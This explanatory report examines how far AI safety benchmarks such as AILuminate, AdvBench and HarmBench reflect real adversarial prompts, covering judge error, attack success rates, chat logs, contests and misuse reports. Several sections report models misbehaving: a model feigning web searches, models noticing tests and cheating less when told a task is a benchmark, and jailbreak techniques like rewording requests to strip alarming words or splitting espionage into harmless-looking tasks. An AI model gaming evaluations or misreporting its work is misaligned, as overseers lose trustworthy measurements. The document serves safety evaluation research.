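# How well AI safety benchmarks represent real adversarial prompts

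## What a safety benchmark measures and what it means to represent real attacks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for judging whether a large language model's answers to them are safe. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text how to reply to what users type. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon or running a fraud, and safety benchmarks are the usual way to check how reliably they refuse. Companies quote the results in documents published with a new model, and auditors use them when advising on release. The results also increasingly feed into risk assessment under the EU's AI Act (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*).

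People who want harmful help have little reason to word their requests like benchmark prompts. They can rephrase, make up a respectable purpose, or ask for what they want in pieces over several messages. How relevant a benchmark score is to their requests depends on how the benchmark was built and on what we mean by "represent."

### The parts of a benchmark

AILuminate is a good example of a safety benchmark because its parts are easy to tell apart. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported that MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs benchmarks for the AI industry, launched it in December 2024. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the team that built an earlier version had found problems in it that would give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the successor.

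A safety benchmark starts from a list of harms. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 categories, from violent crimes to defamation to medical or legal advice without a disclaimer, and defines acceptable and unacceptable answers for each. An answer may describe violent crimes, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. The benchmark has 24,000 prompts. Developers can practise on half, and MLCommons keeps the other half confidential so that nobody can tune a model to the test.

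The tester sends the prompts to the model and collects the answers. The tester needs to be clear about what counts as the model, since a company's own online service may add filters that the bare model lacks. A judge then labels each answer as safe or unsafe. People can do this, but not for 12,000 answers at a time, so most benchmarks use a language model as the judge, called an LLM judge. AILuminate combines several LLM judges and does not disclose which ones. The benchmark then turns the labels into a score. AILuminate calculates the percentage of unsafe answers and converts it into a grade from Poor to Excellent. Every grade except Excellent is relative to a reference drawn from the best-scoring small open models. "Good", for example, means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference.

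Most research papers report the raw percentage under the name attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer. Lower is safer. In notation adapted slightly from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of test prompts, xᵢ is one prompt, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and yᵢ is the harmful behavior the prompt is meant to elicit. The function c gives the judge's verdict, which is 1 if the answer exhibits that behavior and 0 if not. For example, 12 unsafe answers to 400 prompts give an ASR of 3%.

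### How the judge and the number of tries move the score

A benchmark's score depends heavily on the judge that labels each answer safe or unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took the prompts and judges of five benchmarks and ran every combination on 13 open models. They generated each answer once and gave it to all five judges, so differences between judges could come only from the judging. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own judge labelled 97% of the answers unsafe, while the judge from JailbreakBench labelled 12% of the same answers unsafe. The first judge counts almost any attempt at an answer as unsafe, while the second requires specific harmful detail. Across the study, changing the judge tended to change scores more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), although this held for only eight of the 13 models and Khan and Hadfield-Menell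 call it suggestive.

Judges also make plain mistakes. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six of them with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A simple text-matching rule agreed with the experts 56% of the time. The best judge, the language model Llama-3-70B with a purpose-written prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time, which sounds good enough until one tries to measure a small number with it. That judge wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless cases and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for what follows:

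expected ASR = (true positive rate × true ASR) + (false positive rate × (1 − true ASR))

If those error rates carried over to a model that really fails on 1% of prompts, the measured failure rate would be about 12%, nearly all of it due to the judge's errors. A judge that misses many failures would instead make an unsafe model look safe.

The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method got 392 answers per request, its rival got one, and the first was declared more effective. In their own experiment, they sent 160 plain requests, with no attack, to the small open model Llama 2 7B Chat. They drew 50 answers to each at a high randomness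 setting and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 was unsafe. The ASR was 83%. An earlier study, with a somewhat different judge, had reported 31% for the same model on one try each. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the number of tries.

### Where the prompts come from

Most work in this field relies on a few datasets. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024. Four research datasets often appear alongside AILuminate. Researchers built all four mainly to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give an answer it would normally refuse.

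AdvBench is the oldest of these benchmarks. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made it to measure their own automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They describe 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce, and note that most models with safety training already refuse such requests when asked directly. Sent as written, the instructions worked on GPT-3.5 1.8% of the time and never on Claude 2. This suits the original purpose, because getting an answer the model would have given anyway doesn't show that an attack works. But when someone later sends the same list without an attack, a low attack success rate is weaker evidence of safety, because it partly reflects the choice of requests that models already refused.

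HarmBench was a response to inconsistent testing in the attack literature, where Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible set-ups. It separates attacks from "behaviours", which are the harmful things a model should not do. There are 510 behaviours, 110 of them involving images. An attack method takes a behaviour as its input and produces test prompts meant to elicit it. The first release tested 18 methods on 33 models and found that no model resisted every attack and no attack succeeded against every model. One of the 18 methods simply sends the behaviour unchanged, so a HarmBench score is incomplete without the method that produced it. Anyone who uses the behaviours without the attacks is testing only plain requests, even though the results carry the name of an attack benchmark.

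JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. Chao and colleagues wanted reproducible results, so they added a public archive of attack prompts and a leaderboard. They also wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics to catch models that refuse whenever certain keywords appear.

The last of the four, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, thought that researchers were exaggerating how well jailbreaks work, because a model that stops refusing often produces nonsense instead. Their judge accordingly scores how useful an answer would be to the attacker:

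score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1, so a refusal and an empty answer both score zero. The set includes only prompts that the major providers' latest models refused. The same was true of AdvBench, though there it was not an explicit condition for inclusion.

These sets also overlap, so doing well on all four counts for less than passing four separate tests. About a tenth of StrongREJECT and 18% of JailbreakBench come from AdvBench, and another 27% of JailbreakBench comes from HarmBench and a related competition. AdvBench is also repetitive. Of the 520 instructions that Souly and colleagues count in it, all written by a language model, 24 are versions of the same request for how to make a bomb.

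### Direct, indirect, ambiguous and multi-turn prompts

The differences in wording are easier to see in a harmless example, such as a household assistant whose owner has told it not to reveal where the birthday presents are.

A direct prompt states the forbidden aim openly, as when a child asks, "Where did you hide my birthday presents?" In this example, "hide" and "presents" are triggering cues, which are words with an openly forbidden or sensitive meaning that tend to set off a refusal. An indirect prompt has the same aim but doesn't state it. The child might instead say that she is tidying up on Saturday and ask which cupboards to leave shut.

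An ambiguous prompt is a different problem, because whether the assistant should answer depends on who is asking, and the wording doesn't show that. A visiting grandmother and the child could both ask, in exactly the same words, "Is there room in the hall cupboard for a suitcase?"

All of these are single-turn, meaning each is made in one message. In a multi-turn attack, the child might ask what cupboards the house has, then which ones are full, then which filled up this week. No single message reveals her aim. The attack is static if she wrote the questions beforehand and adaptive if she chooses each one based on the last answer.

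Before anyone applies an attack to them, the research sets consist mostly of direct prompts. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues made several passes to remove or alter dual-intent behaviours, which people might want for good or bad reasons, because developers would be unlikely to block them. This rule is sensible for a test in which every item needs a right answer, but it also removes the cases where a real attacker would be hardest to tell apart from an ordinary user. AILuminate goes a little further than direct prompts. Half of its prompts imitate naive users who simply ask, and half imitate users who know some basic tricks, such as giving a misleading context. Every test is still a single message, and none imitates an expert who adapts to the model's replies. Ghosh and colleagues say such a person would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a side study they report, an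 adaptive tool raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

### Three meanings of "represent"

Measurement researchers call the general issue construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) explains as "having measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon". This explanation leaves at least three questions open, and a benchmark can do well on one and badly on the others.

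Coverage is whether a benchmark contains each kind of attack at all. It is close to what *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls content validity. Coverage of attacks is easy to confuse with coverage of harms. AILuminate, for example, covers 12 kinds of harm but has no multi-turn attacks. Category labels can also mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts from a published study against the OpenAI policy the prompts were supposed to violate. One clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine.

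A benchmark is representative in the strict sense if its mix of prompts matches the mix that attackers send. A set can contain every known attack and still not meet this standard. AILuminate's official set has 1,000 prompts for each hazard because equal numbers make hazards easy to compare. These counts are not estimates of how often people ask about each hazard, such as defamation or self-harm. Ghosh and colleagues had companies write the prompts because they consider it almost impossible, given privacy concerns, to use prompts recorded from users without their knowledge.

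How much the mix matters is visible in a calculation by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks. They multiply the rate at which a model fails to refuse by how common the category is in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, so its failure rate was a little over twice as high for hate. But hate was also nearly three times as common in the conversations. The estimated exposure comes out at about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, a gap of roughly six times. (This assumes that real requests in a category resemble the benchmark's, which is a large assumption.)

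Buyers and regulators mostly want to know whether the score predicts failures in use. Even with perfect coverage and a perfect mix of attacks, a bad judge would make the score a poor predictor. In principle, a narrow test could also predict failures well. If the models that best resist direct prompts were always the ones that best resist everything else, a list of direct prompts would at least rank the models correctly.

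Safety benchmarks can disagree about which models are safer, even within one category of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks rank models and found an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but 0.29 for privacy. Two tests that disagree this much about which models protect privacy cannot both predict it well, whatever their prompts look like. Scores can also fall under attack. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models with good AILuminate grades under standard use all did worse under jailbreak attempts. The resilience gap is the drop in a system's safety score when testers combine the same harmful requests with attack techniques, and MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark to measure it.

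### From a score to a failure rate in use

The three questions come together in one sum. Sort the harmful requests that a model receives into types, and let wₖ be the share of requests of type k, so that the shares add up to 1. Then:

failure rate in use = w₁ × ASR₁ + w₂ × ASR₂ + … + wₖ × ASRₖ

Coverage means that testers have measured an attack success rate (ASR) for every type of attack. For the results to be representative, the types must also be weighted correctly, either through the mix of prompts in the test set or when the overall rate is calculated. If both conditions hold and the test prompts of each type behave like real ones, the weighted sum of the ASRs predicts the success rate of real attacks.

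In a hypothetical example, a model has an ASR of 4% on direct prompts and 55% on reworded ones, and attackers reword 40% of their requests. The overall failure rate is 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 55% = 24.4%. A benchmark made only of direct prompts would give 4%, about a sixth of that rate, even if its data contained no errors. If attackers reworded only 10% of their requests, the failure rate would be 9.1%, and at 80% it would be 44.8%. Researchers have found gaps of this general kind, with success rates rising steeply when they removed the alarming words from AdvBench and HarmBench requests or rewrote AILuminate prompts as poems.

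The sum can still mislead because its weights can change. An attacker whose direct request is refused has a good reason to reword the next one, so a model that gets better at refusing direct prompts may shift the mix toward the types it handles badly. Attackers can also try again. With an ASR of 4% per try, ten independent tries would succeed about 34% of the time if every request were equally vulnerable. If instead 4% of requests always worked and the rest never did, ten tries would still give 4%. The average ASR cannot distinguish between these two cases. The sum also measures how often answers are unsafe, not how much harm they cause. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the damage, and 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, without accounting for how bad each failure is.

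Many current models fail on few or no direct prompts, but a model with no observed failures may still have a nonzero failure rate. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 3/n, where n is the number of independent prompts tested. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

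A perfect score on JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours is thus compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. For one AILuminate hazard, with 1,000 prompts, the bound is 0.3%. An Excellent grade is supposed to mean no more than 0.1% unsafe answers, so a flawless run on a single hazard would not establish, at the usual level of confidence, that the model meets that standard. Over all 12,000 prompts, the bound drops to 0.025%, well below the threshold. These bounds also assume that the prompts are independent, and AdvBench's two dozen requests for bomb instructions provide much less evidence than 24 separate tests would.

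More important, the bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Suppose a model refuses all 300 direct prompts in a test, which gives an upper bound of 1% on its failure rate for direct prompts. If attackers reword 40% of their requests and nobody has tested reworded ones, the failure rate on those could be as high as 100%. The upper bound on the failure rate in use is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100%, or 40.6%, and testing another ten thousand direct prompts would not bring it below 40%.

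## What people actually send: logged conversations, shared jailbreaks and misuse reports

The weighted sum needs a share for each type of harmful request. Evidence on those shares comes from public chat logs, jailbreaks posted online, contests that pay people to break models, and companies' misuse reports and private records. None of the sources discussed here reports what share of real harmful requests are phrased directly rather than indirectly, so the 40% in the earlier example remains hypothetical.

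### Public chat logs

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each contain about a million conversations from free websites where users let researchers keep their chats. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Users didn't need an account, but they had to accept a consent agreement and confirm it again before they could type anything. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023 on a site that served 25 models. To keep users interested, they offered side-by-side comparisons of two anonymous models and regularly published a leaderboard.

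In WildChat, at least one of two automatic filters for toxic language flagged 10.46% of user messages. One of the filters, OpenAI's moderation tool, labelled 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual, and about 62% of a sample of English conversations began with a request for help with writing. Much of the flagged material is therefore probably erotic fiction, so 10.46% is not the share of messages that were attacks. The filters also often disagreed about which messages were toxic. Only 3.73% of user messages set off both, although Zhao and colleagues checked some of the disputed ones by hand and found that most were toxic.

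In LMSYS-Chat-1M, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at least one message in 5% of conversations, and sexual content was again the largest category. Zheng and colleagues call a conversation a jailbreak "attempt" if the tool flagged any of the user's messages. This counts users who openly ask for something offensive along with those who elaborately disguise their requests. It is most likely to miss indirect requests, because a good enough disguise gets past the tool. Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that the tool had not flagged. The next version of the tool scored 0.36 out of a possible 1 on a small test they made mostly from toxic messages that the previous version had missed.

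The flagged share also varied a lot between models on the same site. Flagged user messages appeared in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model with little protection, and in 3% of those with Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training. Vicuna-33B produced a flagged answer in about 95% of the conversations with flagged user messages, and Llama-2 in about 6%. Perhaps people who wanted this material chose models that would produce it. The counts include duplicates, so a few users sending the same prompt many times may also have contributed to the difference. If the first explanation is right, a model's weaknesses partly determine which prompts it receives, and the mix of prompts measured on one model can't simply be applied to another.

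WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M each have an unusual mix of users. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both logs, shows a large cluster of WildChat conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues suspect that scripts submitted some of the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in bulk, because many follow the same template. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, uses an extended WildChat that runs to July 2025 but discards everything from September 2024 on, because of huge traffic spikes that mostly did not look like conversation.

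The people missing from these logs matter most for safety. Someone planning a fraud or a poisoning has good reason to avoid a website that openly publishes chats. The logs also leave out customers who reach models through a company's own software and people who give a model tools and let it work for hours. The logs are best treated as evidence about curious, bored and mildly rule-breaking users in 2023 and early 2024, a large group but not the one regulators worry about.

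### Jailbreaks that people copy

Many people who attack a chatbot use prompts that someone else wrote. *Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023) collected jailbreaks from places where people share them, such as Reddit and Discord. A collection like this is useful for coverage because it shows which techniques are in circulation. It can't show how often people use them, since a widely copied prompt and one that nobody ever tried each appear as one entry.

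WildChat fills in a little of this. Zhao and colleagues looked for exact copies of jailbreaks circulating online and counted the seven most prominent:

| Jailbreak | Uses | Users | Share of uses with a flagged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 62% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 16% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 68% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 66% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 61% |
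| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 38% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 71% |

Several of the names suggest that the aim was sexual content, in line with the rest of the log. Narotica was used the most times, but Do Anything Now had the most users, because people used Narotica about 18 times each and Do Anything Now about four. The seven prompts drew a flagged answer in 52% of uses, or 44% if each prompt's success rate is weighted by its number of users. "Success" here means only that a filter flagged the chatbot's answer, which is a much weaker test than whether the answer gave somebody useful help with a crime.

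The seven jailbreaks were used 9,845 times, or about once for every hundred conversations. Even if the filters had flagged every use, these would make up less than 4% of the flagged user messages. The count leaves out less popular jailbreaks, edited copies and any that users invented, and most of the flagged messages were probably not attempts to get dangerous help, so the other 96% can't be assumed to be direct prompts.

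Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, mined WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M for jailbreak tactics that users had invented. This kind of mining finds a wider variety of attacks than a forum does, and it finds them in real use. But the attacks still come only from the users recorded in those two datasets, so they improve a benchmark's coverage more than its representativeness.

### Contests and misuse reports

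Red-teaming contests, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, bring in more skilled attackers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, lists 19 contests since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to more than 20 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

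Unlike most benchmark results, these numbers are current and come from adaptive attackers. But everyone in a contest is attacking, so contest data can't show how common attacks are in ordinary use, and the participants don't behave much like other people. They sent an average of about 1,260 messages each in 12 days. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The successful attacks in such data therefore reflect the habits of a fairly small group who had found something that worked and had a reason to keep using it.

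A contest's rules also shape the prompts people write. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) criticise two older contest datasets, HackAPrompt and TensorTrust, because the players were solving puzzles, such as making a model print a set phrase, and their prompts look like puzzle solutions. Le and colleagues argue that a filter can learn to spot that style and still miss someone trying to steal data. The criticism applies less to a contest that asks for genuinely harmful answers, though even there players win by satisfying the judge, whether or not the answer would work for a real criminal.

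Le and colleagues work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. Although GovTech runs chatbots for the public, their test set contains no attacks from real users. They picked 770 harmless messages from real traffic but had a language model generate all 159 attacks, using techniques from the research literature.

Misuse reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best source of evidence about people with serious aims, because they describe accounts that the companies caught. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage. The group had split the work into harmless-looking tasks and presented it as defensive security testing. A benchmark made of single direct prompts would include neither technique.

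Case reports of this kind prove that a technique is in use, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because a company can only report the cases it detected and chooses which of those to publish. Detection misses attackers whose wording never raised suspicion, so the reports could make disguised prompts look rarer than they are. The choice of what to publish could have the opposite effect, because a clever disguise makes a more interesting case than many blunt requests that were refused.

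### Why the share of indirect requests is hard to count

In principle, a company could take a random sample of its conversations, pick out the ones with a harmful aim and label how each was worded. Direct prompts are easy to find because they contain triggering cues. Indirect ones are harder because finding them requires a detector that works without those cues, and detectors vary widely. Le and colleagues found that one small detector, PromptGuard, caught 16% of the 159 generated attacks, while a general-purpose language model with careful instructions caught 92%.

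Detection errors of this size could badly skew a company's estimate of how many harmful requests are indirect. Suppose that half are indirect, and that a detector finds 95% of the direct ones but only 16% of the indirect ones. The company would estimate that 14% of harmful requests were indirect (0.08 out of 0.555). If the detector found 92% of the indirect ones, the estimate would be 49%. Some requests would go undetected by any detector because their harm depends on who is asking, as in the covert test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO).

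Researchers can more easily count which attacks appear in benchmarks, as in a review of 144 datasets, but that only shows what testers send. Until someone publishes a reliable count of what attackers send, any estimate of the failure rate in use should cover a range of assumed shares for each type of attack, as in the earlier example.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real traffic

A company can check whether its tests predict what happens after release, even without a count of attacks. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An LLM judge checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to predict the rate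 in real conversations after release, then compared the two. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

Their main point of comparison was a more traditional test, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts". These are also messages from real users, but OpenAI selected them because they had drawn bad answers before. The simulation was much better at predicting whether a type of disallowed answer would become more or less common. Among the changes by a factor of 1.5 or more, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against seven for the challenging prompts. Some of the figures for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 show why:

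| Type of disallowed answer | Real traffic, per 100,000 replies | Simulation, per 100,000 replies | Challenging prompts, % unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1 → 5.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1 → 2.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 → 11.4 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 7.7 → 0.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 → 63.4 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 19.0 → 21.0 |

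For extremism, neither model failed any of the challenging prompts, so the test missed a more than fivefold rise in the failure rate in real use. For non-violent wrongdoing, the test score rose to perfect while the failure rate in real use barely fell. The challenging prompts came from real users, so the problem was their unrealistic mix rather than their wording. A benchmark that takes genuine prompts from a log or a contest can have the same problem.

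For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model. It predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the challenging prompts did, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the results, and they warn against treating this result as confirmation. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

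Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether WildChat could replace them. They sampled about 100,000 of its conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, rewrite the last reply. An LLM judge checked the new replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates with estimates from roughly 200,000 or more real conversations per model.

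The estimates were more accurate than one might expect from chats that were two to three years old. Across failures whose rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, and the correlation was 0.65. In the related paper by Williams and colleagues, which covers three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. With errors of this size, an auditor can still tell a common failure from a rare one, but the estimates are less useful for choosing between two similar models. The model with the lower WildChat estimate had the lower real rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

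WildChat did worst on six categories of misbehaviour connected with agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks. These categories include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, and their errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is unsurprising, because two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a greeting.

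Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of these models had also been scored with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know whether ordinary conversations reveal something that carries over to rare and serious failures, or whether Petri's overall scores depend mostly on ordinary failures. Only the first explanation would make everyday chats a useful test of behaviour under attack.

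The study's design limits its relevance to adversarial prompts. It samples conversations at random, and most are harmless. The ChatGPT data excludes temporary chats, business customers, software that calls the model directly, and anyone who has opted out of training. A careful attacker's conversations would probably be among those excluded. The user's messages are also fixed. If the old model refused and the user then reworded the request, the new model receives the rewording, but nobody responds to the new model's own refusal. Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million.

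### When a model recognises the test

A realistic mix of prompts also makes the model less likely to notice that it is being tested. A model that recognises a benchmark prompt may behave differently than it would with a user, in which case the score describes only its behaviour in tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions. None of these tests was a list of harmful requests, but an AdvBench instruction with no conversation around it probably looks at least as artificial.

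Models also reason unprompted about whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, discusses this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

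Noticing a test is harmless if the model then acts as it would anyway, so how much its behaviour changes is more important. Anthropic publishes a figure close to this from audits in which investigators look at a model's internal states and an LLM judge decides whether awareness of a test shaped a choice the model made. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

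A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat on a task, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

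That experiment concerned cheating, and the effect on harmful requests could go either way. A model that suspects a test might refuse more carefully, which would make it look safer than it is, or it might decide that the request is fictional and answer it, which would have the opposite effect. Simulated conversations reduce the problem, since GPT-5.2 showed signs of suspecting a test in them at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. But random conversations contain few attacks, and adding enough to get a usable number may make the set look more like a test again.

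## AdvBench and HarmBench with the alarming words removed

Direct prompts could still be a good test if models refused them because of what they ask for, but if models refuse because of the wording, a good score is little evidence of how they would respond to the same request in different words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested this by removing the alarming language from AdvBench and HarmBench requests while keeping the harmful aim, then sending both versions to ten models. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 3.86% to 87.54%.

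That jump is too large to be ordinary measurement error. But the rewording changed more than the alarming words, and the experiment can't show how often real attackers write this way.

### Triggering cues

Golchin and Wetter first listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two datasets, and found many triggering cues among them. Some, such as "steal", are alarming on their own, while others, such as "in detail" or "without getting caught", become alarming next to a harmful request. Someone asking for advice on theft would have little reason to say that they want to avoid getting caught.

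They argue that these phrases make the datasets unrealistic, because real attackers hide their aims, craft their prompts carefully and make them unlike everyday messages. A direct prompt, by definition, doesn't hide its aim. The word counts therefore confirm that the datasets consist mostly of direct prompts, but the claim that real attackers write differently needs separate evidence.

Researchers already had good reason to think that models react to alarming words. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites several benchmarks, including XSTest, that show models refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program. Golchin and Wetter tested the opposite case, harmful requests without the alarming words.

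### How many different requests AdvBench contains

Datasets that lean on the same phrases also tend to repeat the same requests. To measure this, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. They then compared every pair of prompts on a scale where identical prompts score 1. The share of AdvBench prompts with a near-copy depends on how similar two prompts must be to count:

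| Similarity threshold | AdvBench prompts with at least one near-copy |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 89% |
| 0.90 | over 70% |
| 0.95 | over 45% |
| 0.99 | over 11% |

On the same test, nearly 94% of the problems in a sample of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, were unique at the 0.85 threshold, compared with about 11% of the prompts in AdvBench. The two sets were the same size. HarmBench is much less repetitive than AdvBench, but 16% of its prompts had a near-copy at that threshold, compared with 3.5% of a GSM8K sample of the same size.

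The contrast with maths problems probably makes AdvBench look more repetitive than it is. AdvBench prompts are short instructions that often begin with the same few words, which raises the similarity score even when the requests differ. Golchin and Wetter knew about this effect and chose their similarity model partly to reduce it. Maths problems are usually longer, and each has its own story. Some of the 89% are probably distinct requests that sound alike. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which looked for benchmark questions in training data, found that 60% to 85% of pairs scoring above 0.8 were true duplicates, though the rate for AdvBench could be different.

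For their experiment, Golchin and Wetter used a threshold of 0.9 and kept one prompt from each group of near-copies. This left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and all 200 of their HarmBench prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller set of 50 AdvBench requests, which an earlier team had picked to avoid repeats.

A perfect score is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the benchmark contains fewer separate requests. By the rule of three, if a model refuses all 520 prompts and the prompts are independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/520, or 0.58%. If the prompts contain only 207 separate requests, the bound rises to 3/207, or 1.45%. With 50, it would be 6%. These bounds apply only to direct prompts like those in the test.

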